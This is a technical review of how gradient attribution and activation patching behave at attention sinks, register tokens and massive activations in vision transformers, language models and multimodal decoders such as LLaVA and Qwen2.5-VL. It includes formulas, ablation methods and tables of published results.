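# Gradient attribution at attention sinks, register tokens and massive activations in vision transformers and multimodal models

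## What are high-norm tokens, and what is gradient attribution meant to estimate?

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. They use the gradient, which measures how fast an output score rises or falls as each internal number changes by a tiny amount. A single computation gives the gradient for every internal number at once, so researchers use these methods when testing each part separately would take too long. However, the gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes. Vision transformers, a common type of image-processing network, and the language models that take in their output contain a few unusually large internal vectors that receive much of the network's attention. For these vectors, a tiny change and a realistic one can have very different effects.

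### From image to tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the same architecture directly to pieces of an image. A ViT cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches becomes 256 patches. The network lists each patch's pixel values in a vector p and multiplies it by a learned matrix E to get the embedding e = E p, which enters the transformer. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives this formula and adds that the sequence also includes a learned token, [CLS] (for "classification"), that doesn't correspond to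 any patch.

From there on, each token has a running hidden vector, its residual stream. The network consists of alternating attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token by itself. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for language models of the Llama type as

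hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(Norm(hᵢ))

where hᵢ is the vector that reaches block i and Fᵢ is the block's computation. The same scheme describes the usual vision transformer. Because the blocks only add, a large number that one block writes into the stream stays there until a later block writes its opposite.

The term "pre-norm" refers to the place of Norm in this formula: the network rescales the vector before the block reads it and leaves the stream itself as it was. Llama-type decoders use RMSNorm, and most vision transformers use LayerNorm. For a vector h with d coordinates, and without the learned scaling factors that usually follow,

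RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

LayerNorm(h) = √d · (h − h̄) / ‖h − h̄‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector (its L2 norm) and h̄ is the average of its coordinates, which LayerNorm first subtracts from each of them. Both operations return a vector of length √d, whatever the length of the input.

An attention block turns each normalized vector into a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying it with three learned matrices. It does so several times in parallel, in units that go by the name of heads. Within a head, the score of token j for token i is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head, where d_head is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

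αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Token i then receives the weighted sum of values Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head always distributes its full attention, even when no token is relevant. A token can attend to every token in a vision transformer, but only to itself and earlier tokens in a language decoder.

A multimodal model joins the two kinds of network. The vision encoder produces one vector per patch, a small connector network maps these vectors to the width of the language model, and the decoder receives them in one sequence with the text. The open model family Qwen2.5-VL is typical, except that its connector also merges each group of four adjacent patch features into one (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The merged vectors then enter the decoder's context like any other token embeddings (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). An image with 1,024 patches therefore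 gives 256 visual tokens, and an intervention on one visual token in the decoder corresponds to four patches in the encoder.

### Massive activations, high norms, sinks and registers

Researchers have described the unusual vectors by the size of a coordinate, the length of the vector, or the attention a token receives. These properties often occur together, and researchers sometimes use their names interchangeably, but a token can have one without the others.

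A massive activation is a single coordinate of a hidden vector. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) loosely define it as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. In the text-only model LLaMA2-7B, they measured a largest coordinate of 2,622 against a median of 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 coordinates qualified. In large vision transformers (ViT-L), they found massive activations in CLIP, which matches images with captions, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, but not in MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. MAE had one coordinate that was large in every token, so no token stood out.

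A high-norm token is one whose vector is unusually long, usually because of a massive activation. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each with a magnitude of 0.2, has a length of 12.8. If one coordinate is raised to 2,000, the length becomes about 2,000, and the other 4,095 coordinates add almost nothing to it. RMSNorm then scales the large coordinate to about 64 and the others to 0.0064, compared with 1 if there were no outlier. The block that processes this token therefore receives a vector dominated by one coordinate.

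There is no common cutoff for "unusually long". *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) used a cutoff of 150 for ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 model. Most of that model's patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, a separate group lay far above, and 2.37% exceeded the cutoff. The paper warned that the right value can vary between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as high. That rule is easier to apply across architectures, but it finds outliers in every model, even one whose norms form a single smooth distribution.

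Attention sinks depend on attention weights, not vector size. In their survey, Su and colleagues define a sink token as one that receives an extreme share of attention and carries little information. They count a token's share as extreme if the total attention it receives from all tokens in the sequence exceeds the average total by a factor τ, such as 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is exactly 1 and no token in a sequence of L tokens can receive more than L. With 256 patches, no token can reach a threshold of 1,000, so work on vision transformers needs a lower one.

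In DINOv2 ViT-g, high-norm tokens held little information about their own patch but a good deal about the image as a whole, so they are "uninformative" only about the patch. Darcet and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifier recovered a token's position in the image 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token and 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token. On a standard set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with the high-norm token and 17.1% with the ordinary one.

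A sink can exist without a massive activation. Sun and colleagues trained text-only Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied the normalization. With the standard pre-norm design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how prevalent sinks are, was 46.0%. When they replaced the normalization with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell to 153 while the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another experiment in which changing how gradients flow during training suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. So far, the evidence for this separation comes from language models trained for the purpose. In the pretrained models that people use, sinks and massive activations mostly occur together.

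In a multimodal model, sinks can arise in the vision encoder (encoder sinks) or among the tokens of the language decoder (decoder sinks). *See What You Are Told* (2025) found visual tokens in multimodal decoders that drew high attention despite being unrelated to the word in question. These tokens had massive activations in the same coordinates as the decoder's beginning-of-sequence token, the best-known sink in language models. Papers disagree on whether encoder sinks also act as sinks in the decoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that each encoder sink received on average 1.13% of the attention from output tokens, compared with 1.27% for sinks that arose in the decoder and 0.15% for other tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), however, reports that the language model largely disregards the encoder's sinks. Until these findings are reconciled, a token's high norm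 in the encoder is weak evidence about the attention it receives in the decoder.

Register tokens are added deliberately. Darcet and colleagues inserted a few learned tokens into the sequence after the patch embedding, let the network use them like any others, and discarded them at the output. In the models they trained this way, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from the output. The name "register" refers to how a token entered the sequence and doesn't imply any particular behaviour. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations in only one of the four registers, and that register alone drew most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer.

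### The exact effect and its estimate

To find out whether any of these tokens matters to an output, a researcher can change it and see what happens. Activation patching does this for one internal activation at a time: run the model, replace the activation, let the later layers recompute, and measure the change in a chosen score, such as the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Let a be the activation, for instance the hidden vector of one visual token at one layer, let δ be the change, and let M be the score as a function of that activation with the rest of the input unchanged. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the exact effect is

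Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

The measured effect is exact for the replacement the researcher chose, but a different replacement gives a different effect. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so δ = −a. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value from a different input. These methods change an ordinary coordinate by similar amounts, but they change a massive activation by very different amounts because its value is large and nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the largest massive activation averaged 2,557 across 100 text sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Zero ablation therefore changes that coordinate by about 2,557, while mean ablation typically changes it by 141 or less.

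Activation patching needs one forward pass through the model for every activation. A decoder with 32 layers and 256 visual tokens has 8,192 such vectors for a single image, before anyone asks about individual heads or coordinates. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the write-up of a project that he began at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a cheaper estimate. It treats the model as a straight line near its current state and multiplies the gradient by the change:

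Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ = Σₖ gₖ δₖ

Here gₖ is the slope of the score with respect to coordinate k, and δₖ is the change in that coordinate. Two forward passes give the activations for the original and replacement inputs, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. Every estimate then follows by multiplication and addition. Zero ablation doesn't need the second forward pass. For GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, Nanda estimated that this method reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 on a 100-token prompt, compared with patching each head at each position separately. The estimate is also additive, so a token's attribution at one layer is the sum over its coordinates, and the attribution of an attention layer's output is the sum over its heads.

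The slope can be computed at either of two expansion points, the activation a in the original run or its value a + δ in the replacement run. Both would give the same product if M were linear, but transformers are not linear, and the two products can differ widely. An attribution score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which expansion point was used.

The choice of run for the gradient also affects which experiment the estimate approximates, because the other activations differ between the runs too. Nanda's example uses two sentences about John and Mary that are identical except for the name of the person who hands over a bag. He calls the run that should give the right answer "clean" and the other "corrupted". Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and the gradient from the corrupted run approximates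 this test. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary, which the gradient from the clean run approximates. If either of two heads could supply the answer alone, the sufficiency test picks out both heads and the necessity test picks out neither. If the answer needs both heads together, the results are reversed.

The choice of expansion point alone can decide the result, as a function of one variable shows. Let M(a) = a/(1 + a), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens out towards 1. Its slope at a is 1/(1 + a)². At a = 9, its value is 0.9 and its slope is 0.01. If a falls by 1, the estimate is −0.01 and the exact effect is −0.0111, a tolerable error of about 10%. If a falls by 9, to zero, the estimate is −0.09 but the exact effect is −0.9, ten times as large. Using the slope at a = 0, which is 1, gives an estimate of −9 for the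 same change, which is ten times too large.

The curve gives the attention weight of a token whose exponentiated score is a, when the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens add up to 1. Its flat part is saturated attention, where the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly change it. Attention is also saturated when the weight is close to 0.

### Nanda's warning

Nanda tested the estimate on the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, a text-only model, by plotting estimated against exact effects. The two agreed well for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of nearly all layers. They agreed poorly for the first feed-forward layer and for the whole residual stream at a position. He described the estimate as a decent approximation for "small" activations and a bad one for "big" ones.

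"Small" here means small relative to the rest of the residual stream, because normalization divides by the length of the whole vector. A single head usually contributes a modest part of that vector, so replacing its output leaves the length about the same. The approximation is less reliable when the entire vector is replaced. Nanda expected it to be almost perfect near the last layer, where little computation remains before the output, but it was not. He traced the failure to LayerNorm, whose derivative ignores any change along the direction of the vector itself. He also expected trouble where an important attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1, because the gradient there is near zero and predicts almost no effect even if the actual replacement changes the weight a lot.

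The warning was based on thin evidence from one task on one small language model. Nanda described the project as incomplete and called his list of favourable and unfavourable cases speculation with limited empirical backing. Later work supports the general concern. Zhang and Wang studied five families of text-only models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters and concluded that most of the error comes from how the layers after the patched component respond. Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates that a researcher then checks with activation patching. For that use, he considered false negatives much worse than false positives, because researchers may never check an important component that gets a low score.

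Gradient attribution can be inaccurate at sink tokens in pretrained models because their hidden vectors are very large, so removing one is a large change, and the attention that other tokens pay to them is often saturated. In the sum Σₖ gₖ δₖ, the massive coordinate contributes a very large δₖ multiplied by a slope gₖ that normalization and saturation can make very small. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the product will be too low, too high or about right. A score near zero could mean that the output does not depend on the token, or that it depends on the token heavily but changes little near the point where the gradient was measured.

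## Where do high-norm tokens arise in vision encoders and multimodal decoders, and how?

High-norm tokens form partway through a network, at particular layers and usually on particular patches or words, so whether an intervention affects one depends on the layer a researcher chooses. For vision encoders, the evidence mostly concerns where and when these tokens appear. The most detailed account of how they form comes from text-only language models, and it fits multimodal decoders better than it fits vision encoders.

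### Vision transformers

In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the norms of a few patch tokens begin to separate from the rest around layer 15. By the output, they are roughly ten times those of ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues found no such outliers until a third of the way through training, and only the three largest of six model sizes (ViT-L and above) developed them. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had none, while OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a model trained on labelled images) had them even in the smaller "base" size. The team could not determine which aspects of training were responsible.

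The affected patches tend to lie in uniform background. The team found that patches that later became high-norm tokens were already unusually similar to their four neighbours immediately after the patch embedding, before any attention. This redundancy must therefore precede the high norm.

High-norm tokens did worse on pixels, as they had on position. A linear model reconstructed a patch with an error of 25.23 from high-norm tokens and 18.38 from ordinary ones. High-norm tokens were better for identifying the whole image, by 62 percentage points on the aircraft photographs but only about 3 on ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday categories (69.0% against 65.8%, with 86.0% for the [CLS] token). Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. The classifiers show that the tokens contain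 this information, but not that later layers use it.

The 2026 reproduction, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested these claims on public versions of the same model families and on two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT, which process an image at several resolutions. Its first correction is that high norm and high attention do not always coincide. In DINOv2 ViT-g, the high-norm tokens are nearly the same as those that attract the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, but in ViT-L a token can dominate the attention map while its norm is unremarkable. Selecting tokens by attention may therefore give a different set from selecting them by norm.

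High-norm tokens appeared in the large models, but also in DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, which have fewer than 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP-B had much higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP-H. The small and base versions of DINOv2 had no visible outliers, so the claimed size threshold fits the DINOv2 family better than it fits vision transformers in general.

In DINOv2 ViT-g, high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary tokens to lie in redundant, low-information areas. DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B showed a similar pattern. The difference was small in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2.

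The results on local and global information vary most between models. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary tokens first, then for tokens with the top 2% of norms. Higher is better for the two accuracies, and lower for the pixel error.

| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
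| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S (no visible outliers) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

In the three standard vision transformers with outliers, high-norm tokens were worse than other tokens for reconstructing pixels but better for classifying the image, with accuracy 10 to 18 percentage points higher. The results for predicting position are less clear. In OpenCLIP-B, predictions from high-norm tokens were exactly right slightly more often, but their average error was larger (6.38 against 3.87), and both accuracies are too low to mean much.

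DINOv2-S is a useful control because none of its tokens has an outlier norm. The 2% of its tokens with the highest norms also did worse on position prediction and pixel reconstruction, so some loss of local detail may accompany a relatively high norm in any model. But their advantage in classification was only 1.4 points, so the gain in global information seems more specific to true outliers.

The hierarchical models do not follow this pattern. In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens predicted their own position perfectly but were worse at classification. The reproduction interprets this as evidence that they carry coarse spatial structure, although a perfect score could also mean that they always occupy the same place. It does not establish why the norms grow.

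### How a language model writes and erases a massive activation

The origin of massive activations is better understood in text-only language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues recorded the largest coordinates of the residual stream after every block in Llama and Qwen models. These values rise abruptly when one or two early blocks write the massive activations. The middle blocks change the same coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the residual stream carries the large values forward almost unchanged. One or a few late blocks then cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign.

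The paper counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, or 56 blocks. Blocks 8 and 10, the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5, write the massive activations. Block 54, the feed-forward block of layer 27, and block 55, the attention block of layer 28, remove them. Zeroing the first token's hidden vector after layer 3 makes a change of ordinary size, while zeroing it after layer 15 removes a vector dominated by a few enormous values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the large values appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

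A feed-forward block can produce such a value in one step because it multiplies two functions of its input. In these models it computes

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where x is the normalized vector, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of SiLU on the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B and found that it left the vector's direction and length nearly unchanged. If we replace SiLU(z) by z, coordinate k of the output becomes

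F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀSₖx

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, Dₖᵢ is an entry of W_down, and Sₖ is the symmetric matrix that collects all these products. The output is therefore a quadratic function of the input. For most coordinates, Sₖ is modest. For the few coordinates that carry massive activations, it is very large, and a single eigenvalue λ with unit eigenvector s accounts for nearly all of it. Normalization fixes the squared length of x at d, the number of coordinates, which gives

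F(x)ₖ ≈ λ(s · x)² = λ d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s. Sun and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096. For a vector in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the formula gives about λ. For a vector at 60 degrees to s it gives 1,024λ, and for one that points exactly along s it gives 4,096λ. The same weights can thus have little effect on most tokens and a huge effect on one.

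Because all the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, they become large together, in nearly constant ratios set by the eigenvalues. Sun and colleagues demonstrated these details on Llama 2 7B and reported that other models share the general mechanism but differ in the specifics.

This type of feed-forward block, called SwiGLU, makes the process efficient but isn't necessary for it. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with different blocks and measured the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with a standard two-layer block that uses the GELU activation function, 688 with purely linear blocks, and 637 with attention blocks alone. Attention sinks formed in all four designs, though the last two needed several layers to build up their large values.

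Whether a token triggers the amplifier depends mainly on its position. The first token in a language model can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. That map turns the token's vector towards s. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so later. Full stops and line breaks can reach a similar state elsewhere because in many early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

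This positional explanation does not apply to a vision transformer, where every patch can attend to every other, so none is first in the attention order. A feed-forward block could still amplify a particular direction, but something other than position would have to align the representations of redundant patches with that direction.

### Why normalization turns these tokens into sinks

Once a token has massive activations, the normalization before each block removes most of what distinguishes it from other such tokens. Suppose that two tokens have 4,096 coordinates each. The first has massive activations of 2,000 and −1,000, and the second has 1,000 and −500 in the same two coordinates. Their other coordinates all have magnitudes near 0.2 but are unrelated between the tokens. After RMSNorm, the large coordinates of both tokens are about 57.2 and −28.6, while the others shrink to about 0.006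 in the first token and 0.011 in the second. The two normalized vectors therefore have the same length and point in almost the same direction.

Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama 2 7B, the tokens that acquire massive activations differed from each other before the block that writes those activations, but their cosine similarity approached 1 after it. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input from these tokens in every prompt.

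When only a few coordinates of the normalized vector matter, a token's key combines only a few rows of the head's key matrix. In practice, the keys of these tokens occupied just one or two dimensions of the head's space and barely changed between prompts. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The fixed key then gets a much higher score regardless of the text, and the token becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are not closer to the fixed key and attention follows the content, so the same token can be a sink in one head and not in another.

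Two of the team's training experiments support this explanation. Increasing each head from 8 to 128 dimensions, which leaves more room to separate the fixed key from the others, raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8%. A larger activation adds little once normalization has made the vector nearly constant.

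### Visual sinks in multimodal decoders

A multimodal decoder usually starts as a pretrained language model and keeps the coordinates in which that model had massive activations. *See What You Are Told* uses this fact to detect visual sinks. For a hidden vector x with D coordinates, it computes

φ(x) = max |x[k]| / √((1/D) Σⱼ x[j]²)

where the maximum runs over the known sink coordinates k of the language model. The denominator is the root mean square (RMS) of the whole vector, so φ is the size the sink coordinate has after RMSNorm. A token counts as a sink at a given layer if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model that joins a CLIP encoder to a descendant of LLaMA2-7B, D is 4,096 and φ can't exceed 64. A value of 20 means that one coordinate supplies about 10% of the vector's squared length.

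The sink coordinates are 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 3584 in InternVL2-8B. The threshold came from a plot of φ against attention weight, in which the visual tokens with high attention fell into two groups. Because the rule doesn't use attention weight, it also selects some tokens that receive little attention.

These visual sinks form in the same way as the sinks in the underlying language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2, which matches block 4 in the text-only Llama 2 7B. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* confirms the location with an intervention on the same model. After the second feed-forward block, the visual sinks' vectors turn sharply towards the beginning-of-sequence token's vector. Making the sink tokens skip that block substantially reduced both this similarity and the attention they received.

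It is less clear why particular visual tokens become sinks. The same paper found that they already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 across images when they entered the decoder, so the selection may begin in the encoder or the connector. Sinks were in the background somewhat more often than visual tokens overall (90.5% compared with 82.9% on Pascal-VOC, and 93.7% compared with 90.5% on MS-COCO). This is weaker evidence than the comparison of neighbouring patches in DINOv2.

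The high-norm tokens of the vision encoder form a separate set. *To Sink or Not to Sink* identified them in LLaVA-1.5-7B by a norm above 100 at the encoder's output. Only three to five tokens per image reached that level, and most were below 60. In the decoder's second-to-last layer, these encoder sinks had their largest values at coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, not at 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues' φ test, described above, uses only coordinates 1415 and 2533, so it is likely to miss them.

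Multimodal training produces the encoder sinks' coordinates. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a frozen encoder, no coordinate stood out while only the connector was being trained. By step 400 of the fine-tuning stage that followed, one coordinate had reached 44.0, while the next largest was 18.2.

### Does the decoder attend to encoder sinks?

The disagreement about LLaVA-1.5-7B is partly about measurement. *To Sink or Not to Sink* found that encoder sinks received more attention than ordinary visual tokens in LLaVA and three other models. In TinyLLaVA-3B, for example, average attention was 3.29% for encoder sinks, 3.67% for decoder sinks and 0.11% for other tokens. In InternVL2.5-4B, the averages were 1.17%, 0.54% and 0.34%, in the same order.

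*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, which reached the opposite conclusion, selected tokens with a norm above 75 in the last layer of CLIP. But LLaVA takes its visual features from the second-to-last layer, and *To Sink or Not to Sink* reports that sinks are weaker in the last layer. The two selection rules may therefore pick out different tokens, and a direct comparison would need to apply both to the same images. For now, the claim that encoder sinks attract attention is better supported because it is based on averages measured in four models.

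The papers also disagree about whether sink tokens carry information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* averaged the encoder sinks within each image and concluded that they are largely independent of the input, because the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across 1,000 images. *To Sink or Not to Sink* trained linear classifiers to classify each image's main object into one of ten categories, and reached 86.5% accuracy with CLIP's sink tokens, compared with 51.2% with ordinary tokens.

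Both measurements can be right. If all the vectors share one large constant part, a cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows a varying part about a tenth as long as the whole vector, and a classifier can use that part. A nearly constant direction is therefore poor evidence that a token contains no information about the image.

### What this implies for Qwen2.5-VL

The results for LLaVA don't transfer directly to Qwen2.5-VL. Its decoder comes from the Qwen2.5 language models, so the block numbers for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B are a reasonable first guess for the 7B version. *See What You Are Told* lists coordinates for Qwen2-VL-7B, the previous generation, so a researcher would need to check them before using them for Qwen2.5-VL. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found large groups of near-identical visual tokens in LLaVA but none in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. This makes image-independent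 encoder sinks like LLaVA's less likely in these models, but it doesn't rule out high-norm tokens that differ between images.

The decoder sinks may also behave differently, as evidence from a close relative, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, suggests. This model processes video and sound as well as text. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attention from the last token to the video rose sharply at layer 31, near the end of the network, and went mainly to a few visual tokens. These tokens had much larger norms than most others, with massive activations at coordinates 318, 1819 and 1874, the same coordinates as in the sinks of the text prompt. They were usually at the first visual position of a video frame. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, visual sinks appear at layer 2 and lie mostly in the background.

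None of these results shows which visual tokens are sinks in Qwen2.5-VL, at which layers they form or which coordinates hold their massive activations. The detection threshold may also need to change. *See What You Are Told* used 20 for all six of its models, but *To Sink or Not to Sink* used thresholds from 4 to 25 for decoder sinks, depending on the model, and norm thresholds from 35 to 120 for encoder sinks. A study of Qwen2.5-VL would therefore have to plot norms, individual coordinates and attention at each layer before classifying tokens as sinks.

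## What really happens when a sink token is removed?

Researchers use "ablating a sink" to mean several operations, which can give very different results in the same model. In the text-only model LLaMA2-7B, setting a few massive activations to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text, while setting them to their average values changes almost nothing. An attribution score estimates the effect of one operation, so a researcher has to choose that operation before judging the score's accuracy.

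### What counts as removal

The narrowest operation sets the massive coordinates of a token's hidden vector to zero and keeps the rest. It tests whether later layers need those large values. However, it also rescales the other coordinates, because the next normalization divides by the vector's length. In the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate of 2,000, zeroing that coordinate makes the others about 156 times larger after RMSNorm. The next block then receives the token's ordinary content at full strength, whereas in normal use normalization shrinks that content at a sink.

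Zeroing the whole vector removes the ordinary content as well, but the token stays in the sequence and other tokens can still attend to it. In a Llama-type model, whose linear maps add no constants, a zero vector produces a zero query, key and value. If the vector belongs to the first token, which attends only to itself, it stays at zero through all later blocks, and every other token gives it an attention score of exactly 0. That score can still be higher than most others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that many scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B were negative, while scores for sinks were slightly positive. A zeroed first token could therefore still receive a lot of attention, but its zero value would add nothing to the output.

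Mean ablation keeps what is constant about the token and removes what varies between inputs, so it tests whether the varying part matters. Resample ablation tests the same thing using a value that occurs in the model. Two independent samples of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B typically differ by about 200, which is small compared with the change from zeroing it.

Mean ablation and resampling both need care with visual tokens, because the patches that become sinks vary from image to image. Suppose a patch position holds a sink in 2% of images, with a massive activation of 200, and the same coordinate is near 0 in the other images. Its average at this position is about 4, so mean ablation replaces 200 with 4, which is almost the same as zeroing it. Resampling from the same position in another image would usually swap the sink for an ordinary patch. To preserve the constant part,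 a researcher has to average over sink tokens or draw the replacement from them.

Deletion takes the token out of the sequence, so no token can attend to it from that point on. This tests whether the model can do without the token. The remaining tokens should keep their original position numbers, or the experiment will change those too. The result also depends on when the token is deleted. If a researcher deletes the first word of a text at the input, the second word becomes the first and will usually turn into a sink. Deleting a visual token at the input of LLaVA's decoder removes it before any massive activation has formed there.

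Blocking attention leaves the token in place but stops other tokens from reading it in chosen layers. Let α be the weight that a head puts on the sink, v the sink's value vector and o the head's output. If we set the weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights alone, the output becomes

o′ = o − αv

If we set the score to minus infinity before the softmax, the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again, and the output becomes

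o′ = (o − αv) / (1 − α)

The difference is largest for a typical sink, whose value vector is small. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports such vectors at the visual sinks of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If v is zero, blocking without renormalization changes nothing, while blocking with renormalization doubles the head's output when α is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when α is 0.9. A head that uses a sink to keep its output small would therefore appear independent of the sink in the first experiment and heavily dependent on it in the second.

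These operations also need different attribution scores. For zeroing, averaging and resampling, attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to the hidden vector, with a different change δ for each. For blocking without renormalization, it uses the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Blocking with renormalization moves an attention score to minus infinity, so multiplying the gradient by the change does not give a usable estimate. It therefore makes little sense to compare an attribution score for zero ablation with the measured effect of deleting the token.

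### Zeroing and averaging in language models

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, as well as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

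In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing at most four activations raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to what the paper reports as infinity. Accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 and accuracy fell from 71.94% to 37.50%. In a control test, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not reduce performance.

They then set the massive activations to their averages over 100 other texts. Perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 in the smaller model and 4.88 in the larger one, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 percentage points. The models therefore need these values to be large but don't need them to vary with the text. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, meaning constants that the model adds to its computation. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output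 was nearly identical for every token that attended to them, and it was very similar across texts. (A constant like this can matter a great deal and still receive a low attribution score.)

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 language models. All the inputs were text, although two models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, also accept images. The new study included the beginning-of-sequence token, which most models normally receive but Sun and colleagues had left out by default. The team also calculated separate averages for the starting token and for later tokens, because their massive activations differ greatly in size. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. The table gives WikiText perplexities for ten of the others.

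| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
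| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

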